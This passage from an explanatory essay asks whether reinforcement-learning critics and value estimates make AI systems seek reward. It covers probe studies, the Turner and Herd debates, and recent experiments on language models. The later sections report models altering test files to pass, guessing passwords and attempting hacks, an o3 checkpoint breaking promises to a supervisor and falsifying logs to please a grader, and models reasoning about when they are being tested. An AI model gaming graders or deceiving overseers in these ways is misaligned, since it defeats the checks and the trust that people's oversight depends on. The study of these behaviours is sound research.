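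Leaving out the small changes also lets a probe do well without detecting surprise. Suppose the chance of success is 50% before a paragraph. A TD error of +0.4 takes it to 90% and one of -0.4 takes it to 10%, so a probe that responds only to the current chance of success will rank the two correctly. A better test would compare a paragraph that raised the chance from 20% to 60% with one that cut it from 100% to 60%, because a neuron that encodes TD errors should respond differently to the two.

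Xu and colleagues also switched off 20% of the neurons in earlier layers. The layer-5 neuron's peaks and troughs moved when they switched off the top value neurons, but not when they switched off random ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron form one system. But switching off 1% of the neurons in one layer had already reduced a related model's accuracy to almost nothing, so switching off 20% would probably disrupt much else.

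The search test gives firmer evidence that the probe is useful. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, and a program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Across three models, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the four and 67.3% for the model's own judgement of which was correct. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on GSM8K, where accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random choice. The estimate here helps choose what the system writes, as AlphaZero's value head helps choose moves, but it does so through the search program, and the model may not use the estimate this way on its own.

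### Before any reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues compared value neurons in the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B and in two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. One of these, SimpleRL-Zoo, was trained with GRPO and so had no critic. The other, PPO-Zero, is named after PPO, which normally uses one.

The critic made little difference to which neurons the probe selected. About 44% of the pretrained model's top 1% of neurons were also in the GRPO model's top 1%, and about 45% were in the PPO model's. The two trained models shared about 38%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 1%. However, a critic's influence would be hard to see here because PPO for language models usually keeps the critic in a separate network.

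The overlap with the pretrained model suggests that much of this information was there before reinforcement learning began. Pretraining could plausibly produce it, because predicting worked solutions well requires detecting signs that a solution is going wrong. A less interesting explanation for the overlap is that further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly. A neuron with unusually large activity in the pretrained model would therefore probably also have it in both models trained from it, and a probe might select that neuron in all three.

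Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple learning problems in its prompt, such as a record of choices and the rewards that followed. They found patterns in its activity that matched TD errors. Interfering with these patterns also changed the model's internal estimates of the choices' value, which is better evidence that the model uses the patterns than a probe can give. But the rewards were only words in the prompt. To continue such a record, a model has to work out what the learner in it would expect, and this need not involve the reward in the model's own training.

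Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained several language models in a text maze whose tiles were emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. One emoji earned reward and another lost it. The researchers extracted two directions from each model's activity on rewarded and punished paths, then tested them on tasks unrelated to the maze. The punishment direction promoted words for failure and impossibility, and adding it to a model's activity made the model describe its own state negatively. They conclude that reinforcement learning had used an internal measure, already present in the base model, of how well or badly the model was progressing towards its goals.

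### A baseline from the policy's own activity

Choi and colleagues used a linear probe on a policy's activity to train that same policy. In their method, POISE, the probe replaces PPO's critic and GRPO's group average. Its inputs are the average activity over the last tokens of the prompt, the average over the last tokens of the reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the policy was about the tokens it wrote. The probe learns to predict the reward of a different answer to the same prompt, so it estimates how well the policy generally does on that prompt.

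Each answer's baseline is the probe's estimate from a second answer to the same prompt. To see why, suppose half the answers sound confident and half sound hesitant, and both kinds are right half the time. The probe outputs 0.9 for a confident answer and 0.3 for a hesitant one. If each answer used its own estimate, confident answers would get an average advantage of 0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4, and hesitant answers would get 0.5 - 0.3 = +0.2, so the policy would learn to sound hesitant even though hesitant answers are no better.

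With the other answer's estimate, the baseline averages 0.6 for both kinds because the two answers are independent. Confident and hesitant answers therefore have the same average advantage, -0.1, so training favours neither. In a test with Qwen3-4B, using each answer's own estimate instead cut the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.1% to 40.7%. A version that used only the activity from the prompt, and so needed only one answer, scored 47.5%.

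Using two answers per prompt instead of GRPO's eight or more leaves room for more prompts in each batch. If a batch has $B$ answers, $m$ of them to each prompt, and the baseline is fixed, the noise in the policy update is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b.$$

Here $\Sigma_w$ measures how much updates differ between answers to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ how much they differ between prompts. Writing more answers to each prompt increases the second term. If $\Sigma_w$ is 1 and $\Sigma_b$ is 0.5, a batch with eight answers per prompt has 2.5 times as much noise as one with two.

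Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six areas, including mathematics, code and science. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks, and all methods had the same computing budget. The middle row uses the reward of the other answer as the baseline, so comparing it with POISE isolates the effect of the probe.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
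| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| Other answer's reward | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

They also compared the probe with a critic as large as the policy, measuring both against the success rate over eight answers to each prompt. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the probe was more accurate. Across four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, it was competitive with the critic and often better. The probe had an advantage because its inputs included activity from a finished answer and the critic's did not. In training, PPO with a critic that estimated value at every token scored 49.3% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, close to the 50.1% for POISE.

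The probe stayed accurate throughout training because the program kept refitting it as the policy changed. The value information therefore remained available in the policy's activity while GRPO-style updates changed the policy's weights. The estimate influenced the policy only through the advantages, just as a separate critic's estimate would.

### Why a good policy might contain value

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect value information in a capable policy. Consider an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a temperature $\tau$ that sets the size of the bonus. Its best policy, called soft-optimal, satisfies

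$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}, \qquad V^*(s) = \tau \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}.$$

The probability of each action depends on how its value compares with the value of the situation, so it may seem that a policy must work out both values to get the probabilities right.

But the probabilities determine only the difference between $Q^*$ and $V^*$. If two possible completions are worth 1 and 0.5 and the temperature is 1, the value of the situation is 1.47 and the policy chooses the better completion 62% of the time. If the completions were worth 11 and 10.5, the value would be 11.47, but the probabilities would stay the same. A soft-optimal policy can therefore behave identically on a question it always gets wrong and one it always gets right, if its choices don't affect the result. This is the same gap as in Garcin and colleagues' assembly line, where the inspector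 can judge each part without knowing how many are left.

The relation does say something about changes in value. If reward comes only at the end of an answer and there is no discounting, the value of writing a token is the value of the text that results. With a KL penalty of size $\beta$ in place of the variety bonus, the relation becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

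If a trained model is soft-optimal, the tokens that training made more probable should be the ones that improve the expected outcome. In their search test, Xu and colleagues tried choosing the candidate whose log-probability had risen most between the base model and the trained one. This averaged 63.5% accuracy on MATH500, below the 66.1% for choosing at random, although it helped slightly on GSM8K. Real models may be too far from soft-optimal for the relation to identify good steps reliably. The value in the formula is also that of the best possible policy, whereas the probes estimate the current policy's chance of success. Xu and colleagues use the relation to motivate their search and do not claim that it proves value neurons exist.

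A different theory looks for value in the training calculation. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, ask why GRPO works so well on long answers without a critic. Training works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each internal activity would affect the objective. If writing an answer were a smooth calculation from start to finish, this backward signal would be the slope of the return with respect to the state at each step, and its average would be the slope of the value function:

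$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial G_t}{\partial s_t} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right] = \frac{\partial V^{\pi}(s)}{\partial s}.$$

In a language model, choosing a token interrupts the smooth path, because a small change in activity doesn't produce a slightly different word. The backward signal can still reach earlier positions through attention, which lets the model use activity from earlier in the text. Asadulaev and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of each token.

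One test of the theory used 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The task was to copy one letter (A, B, C or D), and the reward was the probability the model gave to the correct letter. For each checkpoint, the strength of the usable backward signal was multiplied by a measure of how much reward was still within reach. The product had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO, which modestly supports using it to choose when to start reinforcement learning. The answer was a single letter, so the experiment doesn't test whether the backward signal can assign credit across thousands of tokens.

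Even if the hypothesis is right, a slope shows only what change would improve a situation, so it isn't an estimate of reward. Two situations worth 0.2 and 0.8 can have the same slope. The backward signal also exists only during training, because a finished model doesn't run the backward calculation when it writes an answer.

### What a probe leaves open

A probe can predict success from a model's activity even if the model itself makes no such prediction. Question length, topic and notation all affect how hard a problem is, and the model's activity reflects all of them. A probe with 1,024 hidden units can combine these features into an estimate that the model never forms. The linear probe in POISE is better evidence that the model computes part of the estimate itself, but a weighted sum of these features could still predict success fairly well. Similarly, the extra information about return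 in Garcin and colleagues' separate actors seemed to come from the screens those actors visited.

If the model does estimate its chances of success, a low estimate could make it check a calculation, try another method or admit that it doesn't know. A student who expects to fail an exam may study harder without caring about the mark for its own sake, and a language model might likewise use its estimate to do the task better.

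The experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues also don't separate reward from correctness, because their checkers were meant to reward correct answers. A faulty checker would separate them. Suppose the checker accepted any answer that ended in 7, and the policy learned to end every answer that way. Reward would be close to 1 on every question, but only about a tenth of the answers would be right. An existing probe's estimate would then rise towards 1 if it tracked reward, and stay near 0.1 if it tracked correctness.

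The maze study has a related weakness, since the rewarded path was also the successful one. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines that study and two others for evidence that language models have states that work like pleasure and pain. Williams accepts that the researchers found internal states that affect behaviour, but argues that their tests don't separate such states from preferences, judgements of value or role-play. In one of the other studies, Ren and colleagues used probes to predict which of two conversations a model would say had made it happier. The probes were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a model of preferences fitted directly to the choices. Such a choice is closer to a preference than expected correctness is. But the researchers had put transcripts of both conversations into the prompt, labelled as if the model had taken part, so the answers could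 also reflect what the model would say about any assistant in that position.

### The five questions for a model with no critic

A checker outside the model computes the reward, as in the GRPO cases. The probes predict the chance of a correct answer. Some are only slightly more accurate than predictions based on question length, while others are about as accurate as a full-size critic.

Ordinary GRPO does not separately use the model's internal value estimate during training, while POISE turns it into a baseline. A search program can also use a probe of the estimate to choose between candidate outputs. It is less clear whether the model uses the estimate when it writes without such a program. Experiments that switched off neurons suggest that the model needs some of the neurons involved, but not necessarily because they predict success.

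None of these experiments tested whether the model would pursue the estimate or the reward when the two conflict. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the value neurons, which means raising or lowering their activity while the model works. If a higher estimate made the model stop checking its answers, that would be good evidence that the model uses the estimate to judge its progress. Evidence that the estimate was a goal would require more unusual behaviour, such as the model favouring text that raised the estimate but earned no extra reward.

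## Arguments over whether a critic makes a system seek reward

None of the artificial systems described so far has had a clear chance to choose reward over its task in a situation outside its training. People have therefore argued about what a more capable system would do based on how training works. They disagree about whether a critic gives a policy knowledge of reward, and about whether a system that plans using a critic's estimates has reward as its goal.

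### The robot and the reward button

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system's goals without becoming the goal itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts this thesis with the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. In Turner's sense, an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task is optimising reward, whether or not it represents reward internally.

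In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can.

| Step in Turner's argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. | This describes policy-gradient training well, but some systems also plan. |
| Early in training, those computations are about trash, because the robot knows nothing of the button's effect. | A system that already knows about reward could think about it from the start. |
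| Training therefore builds a robot that seeks out trash and puts it away. | Training would also strengthen any thoughts about reward that led to the same actions. |
| Once the robot understands the button, it foresees that pressing it would change what it cares about, so it leaves the button alone. | A robot that bumps into the button before it understands it will learn to press it again. |

Turner's answer to the last reply is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

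Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as moving right in CoinRun. It therefore need not produce agents that want high reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible.

Convergence theorems prove that certain learning methods end up with the best policy for the reward if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. This seems to contradict Turner's view, but real agents don't meet that condition. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A learner that kept trying everything would eventually travel there to take it, but a real agent that tried everything even once would kill itself long before.

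A harder case for Turner is an agent that receives its reward as an input. A curious agent might notice the number, realize that its actions affect it, and consider raising it on purpose. If doing so brought more reward, training would strengthen the habit. Turner's side has two answers. The first is that policy-gradient training learns only from actions the agent has tried, apart from whatever carries over from similar ones. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button at each step, it has only about a 10% chance of pressing it even once in 100,000 steps. The second is that the agent learns simpler habits first. Suppose the robot already succeeds 99% of the time for a reward of 1, and the critic's estimate is 0.99. Another success then has an advantage of only 0.01, so it would barely strengthen a new way of thinking that leads to the same action.

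That second answer holds only while reward-focused thinking and trash-focused thinking lead to the same behaviour. If pressing the button gave a reward of 10, one accidental press would have an advantage of about 9. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on what the agent happens to try, and Turner's argument can't establish that in general.

Turner restricted his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which do no planning. He suspected that the same lessons applied more widely, but he accepted AIXI as one clear exception. AIXI is a theoretical agent that nobody could run, and it pursues reward by definition because it chooses its actions by calculating which will bring the most reward.

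### Search over a value network

Turner doubted that a search like AlphaZero's would make reward the system's goal. The search looks for positions that the value network rates highly, and the network may have learned to give high ratings to something that merely accompanied winning in past games.

The reply is that search corrects such mistakes. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the actual result, so a large enough search tree would depend only on results. The value network would then be only a shortcut for a calculation aimed at winning. Go and chess programs of this kind do give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, which a program that sought captures for their own sake would not do.

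One answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* says that the search averages the network's estimates with the results of random games played to the end. That was true of AlphaGo, but AlphaZero dropped the random games, so it relies on the network's estimates wherever the search stops before the game is over, which it nearly always does. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching every sequence of two moves by each side leads to about 1.5 million positions. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero would need 19 seconds to examine them, and most games last far longer than four moves.

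AlphaZero searches selectively, so it looks much deeper than this along promising lines. But KataGo's losses with ten million simulations per move suggest that an error shared across the estimates can persist despite a great deal of search. With unlimited search, such a program would pursue the result of the game, but with the amount of search people run, it pursues the estimate, corrected by any game results the search reaches.

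### What the policy sees

A simpler argument, also from 2022, relies on the order of events in training. The policy acts, a separate program scores what it did, and an optimiser then changes the policy's weights. The score is not among the policy's inputs. On this view, reinforcement learning is more like breeding dogs that sit on command than giving a dog biscuits for sitting. The bred dogs never get biscuits, so it would be odd to say they sit because they want them.

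One objection to the argument is that many systems include a critic, which does learn from reward directly. Defenders reply that PPO uses the critic only to calculate the update after the policy has acted, so the critic doesn't change the policy's inputs. One commenter pointed out that the actor and critic often share weights. Since training the critic changes those weights, the commenter argued, the actor gets for practical purposes all the information about reward that it needs.

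"Information about reward" can mean several things, and shared weights don't establish all of them.

| | What it requires | Does sharing weights establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about reward | The network's activity differs according to how much reward is likely | Yes, if the critic is reasonably accurate |
| A prediction of reward | Something in the system turns that information into an estimate | Yes, in the value head, though the policy may not use it |
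| A preference for reward | The system chooses the option with more predicted reward even when the task favours another | No |

The gap between the last two rows follows from the arithmetic. In the CoinRun agent, the value estimate is a weighted sum of the trunk's output, so the policy head could calculate it too. Suppose it did, and added $k$ times the estimate to the score of every move. The probability of move $a$ would be

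$$\frac{e^{z_a + kV}}{\sum_{a'} e^{z_{a'} + kV}} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{z_{a'}}},$$

which is exactly what it was before. Two moves with scores of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27%, and adding 0.9 to both scores changes neither. If the policy head added different amounts to different moves, a high estimate could make the agent bolder or more cautious. Even so, the estimate describes how good the current situation is, and choosing by predicted reward requires knowing how good each move would be. The trunk may contain that knowledge too, but a critic that rates only situations gives it no direct reason to.

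The CoinRun agent's policy and critic shared a trunk, yet the agent ran straight through the spot its critic rated highest. So the reply is right that a shared trunk gives the policy access to the critic's information, but this is little evidence that the policy prefers what the critic rates highly. The reply also applies to fewer systems than it seems to, because PPO for language models usually keeps the critic in a separate network.

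Reward can change a policy's weights without a critic, as it does in GRPO. If this were enough to make the policy seek reward, adding a critic would make no difference to whether it did.

The original argument is also too strong. A policy can come to pursue something that is not among its inputs if it can infer what that thing is. Suppose a program rewards a language model for the number of times the letter "e" appears in its answer. A policy that deliberately writes as many as it can is pursuing what the program counts, even though the score is never among its inputs. Whether the policy aims for the letters or the score matters only if the number of letters stops determining the score, for example because the counter breaks and gives full marks to a blank page.

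The comparison with dogs is also weaker than it looks. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, while the dog's brain receives signals from the tongue and nose that help change the connections that led to sitting. This process is closer to a weight update than the breeding story suggests. Some artificial systems also do receive reward as an input. A Decision Transformer, for instance, takes a requested total reward as input and produces actions to match.

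### Human preferences as a critic's estimates

Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain's dopamine system, takes critics much more seriously as a source of goals. *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) argues as follows:

1. In animals, the dopamine system behaves much like a critic. For example, a cue that predicts food half the time produces about half the usual dopamine response.
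2. The same system probably judges everything people care about, including abstract things such as freedom.
3. Its estimates guide people's plans, and over time they also train their habits.
4. A person's preferences are therefore largely a critic's estimates, and someone who could edit the critic of a similar AI system could set that system's goals.

Herd cites two findings as evidence for the second step. Social approval and money produce similar responses in brain scans, and monkeys' dopamine neurons fire when the monkeys are about to learn how much water they will get, even though knowing doesn't change the amount. He acknowledges that nobody has direct data on how the system treats abstract ideas. De Font Reaulx presents a related position from academic philosophy and psychology called valuationism, which holds that minds contain simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour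 and are updated roughly as TD learning describes.

Herd calls the critic a "handle". Developers would prompt a system to think about human flourishing, see which of its internal concepts became active, and raise the weights connecting those concepts to the critic. If the critic governed the system's planning, the system would pursue human flourishing.

The first objection in the comments is that a person's reward system would respond strongly to heroin, yet most people who have never tried it don't want it. The commenter concludes that a person's preferences are not the same as the critic's activity. Someone who examined only the reward circuitry would wrongly infer that the person wants heroin, because the aversion comes from everything the person has learned so far and is stored in the actor.

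Herd agrees that the actor controls much of what people do, but says the critic trained it to act that way, except where that training generalises wrongly. He also thinks the critic takes part in the decision about heroin. A person who considers taking it imagines withdrawal, theft and squalor, and the critic rates those outcomes as very bad. Someone who thought only of the high might choose to take it.

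Distinguishing reward from value resolves part of this dispute. Heroin's effect on the brain is a reward, but a critic trained without it need not predict it. Suppose a person's estimate for taking heroin is -2 because of what they have heard. The first dose brings a reward of 10, and nothing else follows for the moment. The TD error is 12, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the estimate rises to +0.4. The critic's estimate matches the person's preference before the dose, and both may change afterwards. The objection therefore refutes the idea that people want whatever would reward them, but not Herd's claim about present preferences.

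Developers who try to steer a system by editing its critic face the problem that further learning can undo the edit. If they raise the critic's estimate for some outcome and no reward follows, the estimate will fade, as the value of Skinner's click did. To prevent this, they would have to freeze the critic or make the reward agree with the edited estimate. Herd lists shifting values among the problems his proposal doesn't solve, along with deciding what the goal should be and finding the right concepts inside the system. Editing the critic also wouldn't be an option for a language model whose developers had discarded it after PPO.

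Another commenter doubts that a critic could rate abstract ideas without the system breaking down. If thinking about freedom raises the critic's estimate, a person could feel rewarded by daydreaming and never do anything. The commenter expects that evolution tied the critic to a few fixed motives, such as survival and sharing with others, because people could exploit any gap as easily as they can take heroin.

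Herd replies that the critic can learn to distinguish imagination from reality, since imagined events produce weaker signals and real rewards eventually correct the estimate. TD learning does provide some protection, because a thought that never leads to food, such as a daydream about fresh meat, loses its power to strengthen behaviour. It is much less clear whether that correction is fast enough for ideas like freedom, where the real outcome may be years away or hard to recognise.

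Herd also mentions a finding that implies people are poor maximisers of any single quantity. An animal responds strongly to four food pellets if it has never received more, but only about 40% as strongly if it has recently received ten. Its preferences therefore depend partly on the order of its experiences.

### Planning by a learned value function

Herd says his proposal fits Steven Byrnes's account of brain-like AI, which describes a similar system in different terms. Byrnes's agent considers one thought at a time, which may be an action, an outcome or a whole plan. Learned "thought assessors" predict how the thought would satisfy various innate drives, such as curiosity, and a fixed formula combines their predictions into one score. The agent carries out plans that score well and drops the others, so its value function determines what it does as well as training it.

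In 2025, Byrnes applied this to an agent whose reward comes from a button that a person presses. After a few presses, the value function would rate thoughts about the button highly, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make an animal want more. Because the agent chooses plans by those ratings, it would then look for ways to get the button pressed, including ways it had never tried. Byrnes's agent knows about the button and searches for plans, whereas Turner's robot acts mostly from habit and doesn't know about the button while it is learning, so it ends up with the goal of putting trash away.

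One objection to this idea is that a slightly cleverer agent wouldn't stop at the button, because it would realise that the wire behind the button leads to its own reward circuit. But knowing this doesn't by itself change the value function. A plan to bypass the button will get a low score if past learning has attached value to the press, since the plan involves no press, and a high score if learning has attached value to whatever is at the other end of the wire. Both possibilities would fit every press so far, much as the coin and the wall both fitted the CoinRun agent's training levels.

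Byrnes also wrote that a value function that keeps learning will match the reward more and more closely, including the reward's mistakes. For example, an agent that gets reward for human approval might learn that threats produce approval. Developers could stop the updates before the agent learns this, but its desires would then depend on what it happened to experience first, and might extend to new situations in ways nobody intended. On this account, a system that plans with a critic comes closer to seeking reward the longer the critic learns, but it won't necessarily end up seeking reward.

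In a later answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Herd goes further and expects any planning agent that is smart enough to predict reward accurately to optimise it. People seem to be a counterexample, since many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences. Herd thinks they refuse because they vividly picture the suffering of the family they would leave behind, and this outweighs the many good experiences they don't stop to imagine. On this account, an agent that predicted its own future reward more accurately might enter the machine. But the explanation assumes that people choose by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute, and someone who simply cared about their family would also refuse.

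### A learner inside the policy

The meta-learning objection does not depend on the critic. In meta-learning, training produces a network that can itself learn, adapting to new situations without further changes to its weights. According to an answer in the same discussion, ordinary policy-gradient training can produce such a network, and the learner inside it may pursue reward even if the training method does no planning.

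In the example, a simple network with no inputs chooses between two levers. It learns to always choose the left one, which gives reward. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left forever. Turner would expect this, since training has strengthened a habit.

The same method can train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and it still needs no critic. The network receives a record of its past rewards, and the levers are swapped many times during training. After training, with its weights frozen, the network keeps choosing the old lever for a few tries after a swap, then changes to the other one.

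Waiting for a few failures before switching levers can be the right thing to do. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%. Each failure on the current lever is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the odds against a swap start at 50 to 1, four failures reduce them to about 1.7 to 1, and a fifth makes a swap more likely than not. A network trained for long enough on such a task should behave as though it had done this calculation.

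The frozen network's behaviour changes when it receives new information about where reward comes from, so it passes one of the tests that the pole-balancer couldn't take. This is good evidence against any general claim that policy-gradient training can't produce systems that pursue reward. Evolution is a larger example, since it does no planning but produced animals that plan. Those animals mostly don't plan to spread their genes, which also supports Turner's point. Training can produce a planner whose goal isn't the quantity it was selected for.

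The lever network is still a limited case. Its reward appears among its inputs, and its training rewarded it for responding to that number. Getting reward is also the whole task, so the example can't show what the network would do if reward and the task conflicted. If someone falsified the reward record after training, the network would presumably follow the false numbers. Its behaviour also doesn't show that it predicts reward. According to the same answer, a very short rule could replace it: repeat the last choice while recent rewards add up to enough, and otherwise switch. Such a rule tracks reward closely without estimating future reward.

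### What pretraining adds

Turner's argument also depends on what the system can think about when reinforcement learning begins. In 2022, he compared a robot that thinks about reward while putting trash away in a blue room with one that thinks about keeping the walls blue. Training could strengthen either thought if the robot had it before succeeding, but he saw no reason to expect the robot to have either.

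This argument is persuasive for a robot that starts from random weights. But a language model has been trained on text about reward functions, graders and cheating on tests before its first reinforcement learning update. If it reasons about what the grader will score highly, and its answer then earns a high score, training can strengthen that reasoning along with everything else that led to the answer. In a 2025 note on his essay, Turner wrote that he hadn't understood in 2022 that pretraining would make such thoughts available so early, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. A model can come to seek reward this way without a critic, and Turner regards how often this happens as an empirical question.

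## Language models that pursue reward

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether language models pursue reward, or whatever they expect a grader to accept. In one of two early Anthropic experiments, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, using invented documents to teach it what those reward models preferred. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the model then behaved accordingly. A language model can therefore act on what it has read about its scorer. But this model was deliberately trained to do so, and the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training has the same effect.

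In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on invented documents and on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, it then misbehaved in every kind of test MacDiarmid's team ran, including by sabotaging work and helping malicious users. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with two families of open models, which also learned to hack reliably but showed the wider misbehaviour inconsistently.

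### Tricks and goals

A model can cheat without seeking reward. It may have learned one trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, that it uses wherever a task looks familiar.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that some training tasks began at a login screen without giving the model a password and accidentally rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built new tests from environments without this fault. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess a login in every run and attempted more serious hacks in about a fifth of them. The behaviour had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it, which could mean that the model pursues reward, but a habit of guessing passwords or the sole aim of finishing the user's task could also explain it.

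To tell these apart, researchers can change what a model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model, each on its own set of invented memos, news articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader that scores the model in training rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards loops and the leadership wants list comprehensions. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code.

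Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often behaviour $f$ appears in the copy whose documents have the grader $G$ favour $f$ and the developer $D$ favour the opposite. The gap between the copies is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that writes list comprehensions out of habit will have a gap near zero. One that follows its developer will have a negative gap, and one that follows the grader will have a positive gap.

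The researchers first tried documents about one authority at a time, which didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and started using them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt didn't work well either, because models often recognised that they were being tested. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

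To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, possibly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing related models than for judging one model alone.

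### The broken promise

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only with that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

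| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The last column uses log-odds, the paper's usual scale. A rate $p$ has log-odds of $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 1.90 for 87% and -2.31 for 9%. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. The early checkpoint's odds were about twice as high. Log-odds are useful here because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

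In one transcript, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't do the task and wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It decided that the grader would not, so it made the promise and planned to break it.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents mainly changed its behaviour when they described a grader that rewards honesty. Those same documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, and a model that followed its leaders would have kept breaking its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

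The researchers also tested four checkpoints on coding style, training 36 copies of each. The grader's influence grew during reinforcement learning relative to that of users, leadership and an invented EU law. The balance among the other three changed much less. If later checkpoints had just become better at remembering documents, leadership should also have gained influence relative to the invented law. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the others. All of this evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

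### From altered tests to list comprehensions

The best evidence that such behaviour is more than a learned trick comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems. Both had learned to pass by altering the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents about coding style and measured how much more often the models used list comprehensions when the grader preferred them.

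| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned altering test files. A model that had learned only that trick would have no reason to change how it builds lists when it learns that the grader uses different scoring criteria. The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader, which may be less relevant to another company's model.

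### Thinking about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same o3 training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The model remarked that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of alignment tests at first and in 20.6% later, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. It also reasoned more about reward and searched more often for a grader. In one test, metagaming became more common while the model's reasoning got hardly any longer, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

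Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the improvement in the first test reflects better motives or reasoning that the model no longer writes down.

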